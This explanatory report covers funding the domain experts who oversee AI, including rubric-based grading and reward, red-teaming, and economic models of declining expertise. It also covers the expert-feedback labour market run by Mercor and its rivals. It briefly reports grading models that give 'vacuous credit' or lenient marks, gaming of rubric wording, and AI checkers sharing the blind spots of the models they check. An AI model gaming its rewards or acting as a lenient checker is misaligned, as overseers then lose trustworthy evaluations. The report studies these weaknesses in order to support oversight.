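# Funding the human experts that AI oversight depends on

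## What experts do in AI oversight and how they can be paid

AI oversight is the work of checking, testing and correcting AI systems, before release or in use. Much of it depends on domain experts, people with years of training and practice in a field other than AI, such as medicine, law or virology. AI developers, governments and independent testing organisations pay these experts to judge what a system produces and look for its faults. Some pay by the hour, while others offer prizes, grants or long contracts. The form of payment affects whether the experts will still be available and skilled in ten years.

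### From a physician's judgement to a trained model

Suppose a doctor asks a language model what dose of a drug to give a patient whose kidneys are failing. To grade the answer, a physician can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. It might include points for reducing the dose to suit the patient's kidney function and a few more for naming the blood test to repeat. A person or another model can then use the rubric to grade any number of answers.

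*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty clinicians did similar work for Canvas Medical, whose software turns recordings of medical appointments into chart entries. Each clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria to distinguish them. A language model rated how well a note met each criterion, from 0 to 1, and the weighted average became the note's score. The team accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score over three scoring runs was higher than the worst note's highest score. Just over half of the rubrics passed. Each accepted rubric took about 18 minutes of clinician time, or about $30 at $100 an hour. The scoring model then used the rubrics to evaluate seven successive versions of the software,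 producing more than 216,000 scores with no further clinician time.

The same sort of rubric can be used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Software can compute the reward when it can check the answer, as with arithmetic or computer code. It often can't check dosing advice, so the reward has to depend on somebody's judgement.

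*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) shows how little expert judgement the method needs. The team, at the investment firm Vanguard, trained a model to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites on a scale of 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The team reduced the explanations to four weighted criteria and checked a grading model's marks against held-back expert grades. The training reward combined the grading model's marks with an automatic measure of search success.

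Partial marks let the model learn from more questions. The training method samples eight attempts per question and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Under pass-or-fail marking, a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). Partial marks give a near miss a higher reward than a hopeless attempt. Bansal and colleagues found a usable spread of rewards in 44% of groups with their blended reward, compared with 6.5% with pass-or-fail, and recall in the top three search results rose by up to 6%. About 100 expert judgements helped steer training on 79,000 questions, but these came from a public collection of general queries, so the experiment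 tests the method more than its use in finance.

That leverage also multiplies mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents "vacuous credit," in which a grading model awards marks for a criterion even though the answer lacks the required information. Correcting one such mark can change an answer's advantage from positive to negative, which means training had been reinforcing an answer it should have discouraged. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists gaming a rubric's wording among the unsolved problems.

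Models can write the rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used models to draft 7 to 20 criteria per question from reference answers, because expert-written rubrics in medicine and science were scarce. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a model-written rubric at two cents. On the first four versions of the Canvas software, the note rankings from two clinicians' rubrics matched each other clearly better than those from a model's rubric matched a clinician's. On the last three versions, the model's rankings matched a clinician's at least as well as two clinicians' matched each other, partly because nearly all the notes had become good, which made every ranking noisier. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics missed the fine-grained clinical criteria in human ones. Shah and colleagues recommend using both kinds and keeping enough clinician-written rubrics to check the model-written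 ones against.

### Three kinds of work

Expert feedback means the answers, ratings, corrections and grading criteria (such as a rubric written by a physician) that experts provide and developers use to train or judge a model. Developers order most of it, along with companies like Canvas Medical that build products on other firms' models.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault. A virologist, for example, might try to get dangerous laboratory advice from a model that should refuse to give it. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it had worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. Governments also supply red-teamers. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries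 out tasks for users, and the centre's security specialists searched it for vulnerabilities.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. Government institutes and independent evaluators run many of them, and developers commission others. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, for example, lists independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which experts try a model on tasks from their own work. Models now do much of the routine grading. The *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It treats testing whether an AI system can perform specialised tasks at a professional level as a separate kind of test that requires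 domain expertise.

These kinds of work overlap. A rubric used for training can later be used for evaluation, and what a red-teamer discovers often makes a good test question.

### Why a layperson cannot take over

Laypeople can find it hard to spot wrong answers that sound plausible. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) showed members of the public a mix of doctors' answers and AI answers that physicians had already sorted by accuracy. The participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Laypeople did better in a more recent survey, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), which gave 115 people fifteen pieces of chatbot advice, five of them wrong. The share who thought a wrong piece was accurate ranged from 11% (heartburn) to 36% (headache with disturbed vision). The researchers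 decided which advice was wrong without a clinician. Laypeople seem to catch many errors, but not reliably enough to depend on them for symptoms like the headache.

Seniority may matter even among doctors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors look for factual errors in ChatGPT's replies to 70 real questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. Of these questions, 30% concerned dosing. A pharmacology specialist with 23 years' experience reported errors in 39 replies, while two junior doctors, with one and four years' experience, reported them in 32 and 23 respectively. One reply described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. However, the study used an old version of ChatGPT (3.5) and very few raters, and the less experienced junior doctor flagged more replies than the other. The errors were also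 only suspected, and nobody independently checked them all.

A layperson can do part of the job. A pre-medical student should be able to apply the rubrics in *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, without expert judgement. Grading is harder when the rubric's writer did not foresee the answer. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink report that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) asked models for a plan to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide. Biologists wrote the rubric and a model applied it. When experts regraded a small sample of the plans that the model had passed, they marked down more than 70%, mostly because the plans did not name the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric required the name, but the grading model had been lenient. Only somebody who knows how such experiments go wrong can judge whether the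 rubric should require it. *Long-Form Tasks* also reports that little of the effort spent on one rubric carries over to a task in another scientific field.

Overseeing systems already in use also depends on experts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Overseers must be able to recognise a bad output to know when to intervene.

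### Stock and flow

The people able to do this work are a stock, and the hours that buyers purchase each month are a flow. Canvas Medical bought 919 hours from its twenty clinicians over five months, or about two hours per clinician per week. At the $100 hourly rate, this cost roughly $92,000 and gave the company the use of twenty clinicians' training, which other people had paid for. A buyer can double the flow quickly because practising doctors can start within days, but nobody can double the number of experienced pharmacologists within a year.

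The drug information centre in Hannover gives an idea of where such people come from. Physicians and pharmacists there draft a reply to each question, and a senior physician discusses the draft with them and signs it off. The hospital wants answers, but it presumably gets better pharmacologists as a by-product. If a chatbot produced the draft in seconds and the senior physician corrected it alone, the hospital would still have its answer. The junior would have lost the exercise. (Whether AI is already removing work of this kind is a question for the evidence on jobs and skills.)

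Each company that buys experts' time does better if someone else pays for their training and practice. A developer that paid for a doctor's specialist training could not stop her from selling her judgement to a rival afterwards, and her patients would gain more from the training than the developer did. Skills also fade without use, but a company that needs a doctor to write a rubric once a year has no interest in paying for the ordinary clinical work that keeps her competent in between.

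High fees may help maintain the supply of experts by attracting people to a profession, but they may not be enough. A student who chooses medicine today will not be a specialist for about a decade, and she has to guess whether the fees will last that long. It is also doubtful that grading answers exercises the same skill as treating patients, so experts might slowly lose their skill even if the hourly work pays well.

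### Ways to pay

Push funding pays for effort before anyone knows the result, while pull funding pays only when someone delivers a result. For example, a health ministry that wants a reliable test of AI advice on drug dosing could use either kind.

A funder could offer a prize to whoever submits the best test by a deadline. The losers get nothing for their work, so the competitors bear the risk of failure. A bug bounty works like a standing prize, with a payment for each fault someone finds.

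With a grant, the ministry would pay a university department to spend two years trying to develop the test. The department would get the money once its proposal was approved, and the ministry would bear most of the loss if nothing useful came of the research.

Procurement means buying a specified product or service under contract, such as 500 questions with rubrics at an agreed price. The ministry pays on delivery or when the supplier reaches an agreed milestone. If the price is fixed, the supplier covers any cost overruns, but the ministry still bears the risk of having specified the wrong test.

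An advance market commitment is a funder's binding promise, made before suppliers invest, to buy or subsidise any product that meets set terms. The funder pays only when a qualifying product exists and a buyer takes it, so suppliers bear the risk that their product does not work but worry less about finding a customer. The promise has to be binding because otherwise the funder could wait until suppliers had spent money they could not recover and then force down the price, which economists call hold-up.

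With a standby payment, the ministry would pay pharmacologists to stay in practice and be available when called, whether or not it ordered any tests that year. The ministry would bear the risk of paying for expertise it never used.

Ordinary hourly pay is closer to push funding than to pull, because the buyer pays for the expert's time even if the work turns out to be useless. Unlike a grant, it may stop at a week's notice.

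### Four questions for any scheme

Does the scheme give experts a steady income? Two hours a week with no promise of more will not keep anyone in a specialty.

One test of a payment scheme is whether it trains new experts. A scheme can pay veterans well and still leave beginners no work to learn from. It may even discourage the veterans. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent twelve weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts who helped were uneasy about putting their own knowledge into its training data.

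Paying experts for careful work is hard because a buyer who lacks the expertise cannot easily tell a careful judgement from a hasty one. Szymanski and colleagues heard complaints of fatigue from experts doing repetitive tasks. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) observed experts checking AI answers about scientific papers, and only one in ten set out to verify the citations. One remedy is to plant known errors and count how many the expert finds. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI judge of teaching videos, and experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores. A scheme that pays experts the same whether they catch or miss an error gives them no financial reason to do better.

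One test of a way of paying experts is whether it leaves them independent of the developer. Canvas Medical made the software under test, paid for the clinicians' rubrics and funded the study, and five of the clinicians co-authored it. These ties don't make the scores wrong, but an expert who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the product, and a hospital deciding whether to buy it can't tell whether she did.

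## Whether AI shrinks the supply of experts, and whether oversight will still need them

Paying to maintain a supply of experts makes sense only if the supply would otherwise shrink and AI oversight will still need those experts. Neither condition is certain. The case that the supply will shrink rests largely on two economic models from February 2026, which reach that conclusion in different ways.

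### How automation could stop experts from forming

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat expertise as a stock that practice fills and forgetting drains. Their core equation is short:

change in S per year = T_m + T_sim − d × S

The stock of human experience, S, grows with the time people spend on routine work (T_m) and practising in simulations (T_sim), and it fades at rate d. Routine work here means work whose results people can measure, so that a machine can learn it. The stock stops changing when gains equal losses, at S = (T_m + T_sim) / d.

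Experience then affects the cost of checking a machine's work. That cost is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was good, divided by S. A firm checks a task only if the cost is less than it is willing to spend. The last step is to assume that people do less routine work as AI becomes able to do more tasks, which lowers T_m and, in turn, S. Checks become more expensive, so firms stop checking some work they would have checked before. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop.

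Suppose trainee pharmacologists spend 60% of their time on routine cases, never use simulations, and lose a tenth of their experience each year. Their experience settles at the equivalent of six years of practice (0.6 divided by 0.1). If AI takes over half of the cases, their experience settles at three years, and every check costs twice as much. Experience takes about seven years to fall halfway to that new level, so a hospital could automate its junior work and not notice a problem for a long time. To keep their experience at six years, the trainees would have to spend 30% of their time in simulations, which treat no patients and earn the hospital nothing.

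The equation for S leaves out time spent checking AI output, so experts in this model learn nothing from reviewing machine drafts. That assumption is probably too strong. A junior who reviews drafts with a senior physician and hears why one was wrong presumably learns something, though perhaps less than she would from writing the draft. If checking taught as much as doing, the loop would largely disappear.

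The assumption about routine work may also be wrong. If AI makes drug advice cheap, hospitals may ask for far more of it, and juniors may see as many hard cases as before. The core model also holds experts' wages fixed. In one of the paper's extensions, pay rises faster than experience, so more experienced checkers cost more per task instead of less.

Simulation might do more than the example suggests. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to generate realistic practice cases that teach faster than ordinary training on the job. But a fuller version of their equation multiplies education by practice, so no amount of study makes up for having no practice, and it gives simulated practice less weight the less realistic it is. They also think simulation can bring people only up to the edge of current knowledge, because a machine can learn any task that a computer can simulate perfectly.

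### Experts who sell what they know

Existing experts may also sell the knowledge that replaces them, which Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse. When a lawyer corrects an AI's contract or a doctor grades its advice, the correction leaves a record that a developer can train on. In Catalini and colleagues' economic model, each hour of checking adds an amount β to the stock of usable knowledge, where β measures how efficiently digital systems capture what the expert did. More recorded knowledge makes automation cheaper and makes more tasks possible to automate. An expert who foresaw this would gain little by refusing the work, because a colleague with similar knowledge could take the fee instead. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everybody ends up worse off.

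If Catalini and colleagues are right, funders of oversight face a tradeoff. More expert hours improve today's checking, but they also reduce later demand for the same experts if the records are used for training. The argument is still tentative. The core model takes the growth of AI as given and leaves out the feedback from experts' records to keep the mathematics manageable. Catalini and colleagues also do not estimate β. The curse should be weaker in fields that keep producing new problems. For example, a record of how doctors adjust doses of today's drugs is not much help with a new drug.

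### When people stop learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a worse outcome in which no junior jobs are lost, but people stop learning because AI's advice is good enough.

Everyone in the model needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and the details of her own case, such as a patient's symptoms. The details are worthless without the general knowledge. When a person makes an effort to learn, she understands her own case better and also adds a little to what her community knows. She gains almost nothing from that addition herself, so she considers only her own case when deciding how much effort to make. AI advice about her case therefore gives her less reason to learn, and she adds less to what the community knows.

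General knowledge also goes out of date. Let X be its precision (the higher X is, the smaller the community's typical error). From one period to the next it changes according to

1 / X_next = Σ² + 1 / (X + k × e)

where e is each person's effort, k is how well the community pools what people learn, and Σ² is how fast the world changes.

The tipping point depends on whether people choose enough effort to maintain the community's knowledge, X, when X is already small. The formula implies that holding a small X steady takes effort roughly proportional to X². The return to effort depends on the chance of getting the general part right, which is roughly proportional to the square root of X. If a 1% fall in the return reduces effort by ε%, people choose effort proportional to X to the power ε/2. When ε is greater than 4, this power is greater than 2, so for small X people choose less effort than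 is needed to maintain it. Knowledge then shrinks, which lowers the return to effort further, and it eventually falls to zero.

When ε is above 4, a community's long-run knowledge depends on how much it starts with. Below some threshold its knowledge disappears, and above the threshold it settles at a high level. Better AI advice raises the threshold and lowers the high level until, at a critical accuracy, the two meet. As AI improves past this point, the high level no longer exists, and long-run knowledge drops suddenly to zero in every community.

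An elasticity of 4 is a high threshold, since it means that a 10% fall in the return to effort cuts effort by 34%. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the actual elasticity and describe their analysis as purely theoretical. They suggest that effort is less elastic in medicine, because compulsory years of training set a minimum and the difficulty of advanced material sets a rough maximum. Below 4 the trap does not exist, but shared knowledge still declines as AI advice improves, and it approaches zero as the advice approaches perfection.

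Some evidence supports this mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public, as people took their questions to AI tools instead. Those people may have got good answers, but others couldn't read them.

The basic model also assumes that only people produce new general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some too, knowledge no longer falls to zero, because AI keeps adding to it. They point to games, the search for algorithms and formal proof as fields where AI already makes real discoveries, since software can check the results. The basic model therefore fits mathematics poorly but fits medicine better, because it may take years of watching patients to find out who was right.

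Their remedy is to add noise to AI advice. A regulator would suppress the advice entirely until knowledge recovered, then allow it with a cap on its accuracy. This would be hard to defend to a patient who got the worse advice.

Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no older generation, because everyone in it is identical and lives for one period. Real communities have senior people whose job is to pass on general knowledge, and AI advice does not remove their reason for doing it. Robbins borrows the grandmother from the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who studied how women past childbearing age help younger relatives survive. In the model, senior people would add a constant amount to shared knowledge in every period, which would remove the zero just as knowledge from machines does. Robbins wants permanent posts for senior practitioners in medicine, law,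 engineering and education, who would audit AI output over time and have the authority to correct it.

Robbins is right about the mathematics, but she assumes a constant inflow of senior experts. Today's senior experts learned their trade by practicing as juniors. If juniors now lose that practice, as Catalini and colleagues fear, the inflow will last for about one career. Somebody would also have to pay for the posts.

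### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed American figures fit the start of the Missing Junior Loop. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records to follow a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how far a language model could automate their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group is about 19% smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than shedding more of them, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks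 rather than to assist with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that this is a description, not an estimate of what AI caused. More exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. But the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

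These figures are less informative about the experts AI oversight needs. American doctors seldom start work before they are 26, so few would be in the 22-to-25 group. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary by the same team, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The evidence is therefore least reliable in health care, one of the sectors that matter most for oversight.

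*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a post for France's central bank, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). French press reports give a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations (Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*) and 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29 (Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*). But fewer contracts also ended, so part of the fall may only mean that fewer posts came free. Firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence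 and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, partly because firms' use of AI is still modest.

Canadian evidence is weaker still. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Banque du Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* likewise finds little sign of a large effect, but some indications that certain people are finding it harder to get work in the most exposed occupations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers found that hiring of exposed young workers fell in the United States and Britain. They date the declines from 2022, which is early for ChatGPT to have caused them.

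It seems likely that fewer young people are getting a first job in office occupations exposed to AI, and AI is one of several possible causes. Nobody has yet shown a shortage of new specialists in medicine or virology, but the number of experts falls so slowly in the model that a shortage would probably not be visible yet.

### Skills that fade

Established experts can lose skill as well, and this may happen much faster. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, continued to do some without the AI. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI was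 introduced, and in 22.4% of their unaided examinations in the three months after.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the long term, so the drop may have another cause. The patients may have differed, and the centres were busier in the second period. One study of one procedure cannot settle how quickly experts lose skill in general. If the drop is real, though, experience in this sort of skill fades far faster than a tenth a year. Oversight depends on this skill, because a doctor who finds less on her own is less able to notice what the AI has missed. The doctors still did some work without AI, and that did not prevent the drop, so an occasional day of practice may not be enough either.

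### Why scarce experts may become more valuable

In *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that automation can raise or lower an occupation's wages, depending on which tasks it removes. If a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so wages rise but fewer people qualify. Wages fall and employment grows when it takes over the hard parts, because less expert people can then do the job. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of American data. Accounting clerks, for instance, lost mostly simple tasks to computers, and afterwards there were fewer of them and they earned more.

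An expert who used to draft advice and now only checks a machine's drafts looks more like the accounting clerk. One finding from the payroll data is consistent with this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice rather than from books, and had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge that is already written down.

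Higher pay should attract people to a profession, which is the best reason to expect the supply of experts to keep up without intervention. But in the mechanism Autor and Thompson describe, automation makes a job harder to enter when it removes the easy tasks, because those were often the ones beginners could do. A rising fee for expert checkers therefore doesn't, on its own, show whether the market is working or the supply is running out.

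### Copying judgement into software

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still argue that oversight needs only a few experts for a short time, if developers can record how good experts judge and have software apply it. The rest of the profession could then shrink without much harm to oversight. At Canvas Medical, for example, clinicians wrote the rubrics once and a model did the scoring from then on. The software might even judge better than the experts. Research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 has shown that simple mechanical rules often beat the unstructured judgement of clinicians.

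Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, cite this research and tried the approach on AI answers about the news. All are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds such graders and so has an interest in the result. They first spent several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners in several fields, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. The interviewers showed them AI answers and asked what they had noticed, what they had compared it with, and what would have changed their minds. A small team turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts, most of whom had not helped write the standards, then applied them independently to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Finally, the team adjusted an AI grader to match the experts' labels as closely as possible and tested it on answers they had held back.

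The grader did well on narrow questions. One task was to sort an answer's cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. On about 150 held-back citations, two experts agreed at 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The grader scored 0.81 against the experts' settled labels on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.97 at spotting state-controlled outlets and 0.86 at judging whether an answer was politically neutral. The experts agreed at only 0.65 on which way an answer leaned, just under the minimum the team had set.

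Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to build graders for source quality without expert help. The expert-guided grader's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79, compared with 0.30 for Codex's grader and 0.03 for Claude Code's. The comparison doesn't quite establish their conclusion that a capable model cannot replace the experts' reasoning, because the expert-guided grader had been repeatedly adjusted against expert labels, while the agents had a short description of the task, unlabeled examples and one round of revision. With the labels and more time, the agents might have closed much of the gap. The experts' own categories also defined what counted as a bad source.

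When the expert-guided grader ranked whole answers by the overall quality of their sources, its ranking correlated with the experts' at only 0.37. This was better than the agents' 0.16 and 0.14, but it is a weak basis for deciding which of two models a hospital or a newspaper should buy. Goldfarb and colleagues have also not yet reported results on factual accuracy, which they expect to be harder. News is very different from drug dosing, and they acknowledge that each new field needs its own experts and standards and that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

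Even so, the experiment supports a good part of the sceptic's case, since two experts and an adjudicator supplied the labels for each test. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that the profession can shrink, because the method relies on people with decades of practice in making real decisions. The team also plans to replace about a third of its test questions as the news changes, and experts will have to judge the answers to the new ones.

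### Checkers with the same blind spots

If an AI grader fails on the same answers as the model it grades, its approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose a model gets one answer in ten wrong. If a checker misses a tenth of these errors, regardless of type, 1% of all answers are undetected mistakes. If the checker learned from much the same text as the model and misses six in ten of the errors, 6% are. A firm that tracked only how many answers had been checked couldn't tell the two checkers apart.

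Catalini and colleagues build this into their model. A firm uses whichever check is cheaper, human or AI, and the price of the AI check falls towards zero as computing power grows. When AI does the checking, the model multiplies the rate at which systems drift from what people want by a penalty much greater than 1. The share of work that firms appear to have checked rises while the systems get worse. But the size of the penalty is assumed, not measured. A firm could reduce it by using a checker from another developer, or one that looks things up instead of relying on what it learned in training. Forum AI's expert-guided grader runs on Claude Code, so if it graded Anthropic's models, a model from the same family would be doing at least part of the grading.

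The lenient grading of the petunia plans at the UK's AI Security Institute shows how such a failure can look in practice, because nobody would have noticed it if biologists had not looked again. (Leniency does not have to come from a shared blind spot, though.)

Some fields hardly need this second look. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples of work where checking an answer is much easier than understanding how the machine found it. Experts are needed most where it takes years to learn whether an answer was right, or where a mistake can look like good work.

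How many experts such checking requires depends on the kind of error. To estimate a grader's error rate to within two percentage points, when it is around 10%, an evaluator needs experts to regrade about 860 randomly chosen answers. This number stays the same whether the grader marks ten thousand answers a year or ten million. At ten minutes each, it comes to about 144 hours, or less than a month's work for one person. Rare errors are a different matter. To be 95% confident that a grader passes a dangerous answer less than once in 10,000 times, experts would have to check about 30,000 answers and find nothing wrong, which would take 5,000 hours at the same pace. (Keeping people attentive through that many correct answers is expensive in its own way.)

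Neither amount of work would do much to sustain a profession. A month of checking a year will not keep a pharmacologist in practice, and few buyers will choose to pay for 5,000 uneventful hours.

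## The commercial market for expert feedback: Mercor and its rivals

AI companies already buy a great deal of expert judgement without any scheme to maintain the supply. They pay for experts' hours only when a model needs work. They buy many of these hours through platforms, companies that recruit experts, assign tasks and keep part of the fee. Three 19-year-olds from the San Francisco Bay Area founded Mercor, one of the best-known platforms, in 2023. Its rivals include Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake.

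### One job from advertisement to cancellation

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work for a feature in The Verge, which another site reposted as *你可能會是下個目標* (Dzieza, 2026). One of them, whom he calls Katya, had moved into content marketing and found that AI had taken over much of it. A LinkedIn ad for copywriting from $45 an hour led her to Mercor's website, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a contract. She had to agree to a background check and install software that monitored her computer.

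Hundreds of people on the project were writing questions for a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a rubric that defined that answer. A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Katya's managers called the customer "the client" and did not tell her whose model she was training. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good.

Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment. The next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call scheduled for 45 minutes later. A later project was nearly identical to the cancelled one but paid $8 an hour less and also required her to find questions that the model got wrong.

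Under Mercor's published rules, contractors' weekly limit drops to zero hours while a project is paused. Mercor may give little notice before work ends. It does not extend contracts, and anyone who wants more work has to apply again. Contractors cannot negotiate their rate once a project has begun.

People in the industry told Dzieza that the stops and starts come partly from the way developers build models. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and asks a platform for chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, then wait while the developer trains on it and measures the effect. The developer may next want a different kind of question, or only organic chemists, or nothing more. If the new tasks take longer than the platform estimated, the platform has to cut pay, rush the work or lose money.

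It makes sense for a developer to wait for results before ordering more data. The developer or the platform could pay the chemists to stay available during the wait, but neither has much reason to when plenty of other people will wait unpaid.

### Where the money goes

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it, or $560 million, came from companies that make large general-purpose models. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

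Most of that money passes through Mercor to the experts. 茄子 (2026) puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year, in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. (The summary also mistakenly calls the 70% a year-on-year rise.) Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If two-thirds goes to the contractor, a developer that pays $270 for an hour of a doctor's time sends $180 to the doctor and $90 to Mercor, which has to cover its staff and other overheads from that $90.

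Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If $410 million over 26 weeks were split evenly among them, each would get about $525 a week. That would pay for about six hours of work at the average rate in late 2025, which was $90 an hour (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). The estimate is rough because the headcount dates from early 2026 and the average rate covers both lawyers and people who label videos. Even so, the work looks much more like a side job than a main source of income.

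Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts who get paid to train AI. If five million people had shared the half-year's payments equally, each would have received $82. Presumably most have registered but are not working. The 30,000 who work in a given week make up less than 1% of the network.

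Foody also announced on 10 November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation of October 2025. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that part of the money bought shares from employees, and that the company has not disclosed how much. In June, Foody had said that annualised revenue was above $2 billion. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so it does not mean that customers have committed to buying that much.

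### Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake

Mercor's rivals are hard to compare with it in size because they tend to advertise the number and quality of their experts rather than their revenue. Surge AI, for example, promotes its Supreme Court litigators and McKinsey principals. It offered up to $1,000 an hour to startup chief executives and venture capital partners, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Surge also has lower-paid workers on its work platform, Data Annotation Tech, who often learn that they have lost their job when they log in and find an empty list of tasks, which they call "the dash of death".

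Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees. *Breaking Even April 8, 2026* (2026), from Breaking Even This Week, an anonymous newsletter about this kind of work, reports that Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company in 2025, and that OpenAI and Google then withdrew their contracts because they did not want to rely on a competitor's partner. It also reports that effective pay on Outlier, Scale's platform for contractors, fell from about $50 to $20 an hour. The pay figures are unconfirmed, because the newsletter took them from an article on DNYUZ, a site that republishes other outlets' stories.

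Handshake began as a job site for people early in their careers. In August 2025 it counted over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier and 26% more applications per posting. That year it began placing job seekers in AI training work. The company can therefore recruit many people who might otherwise have taken a junior job.

Workers often sign up with several platforms and take whatever work comes first. This should help them when one platform runs out of tasks, but less when demand falls across all of them, since the platforms sell to many of the same developers.

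### Advertised rates and a year's income

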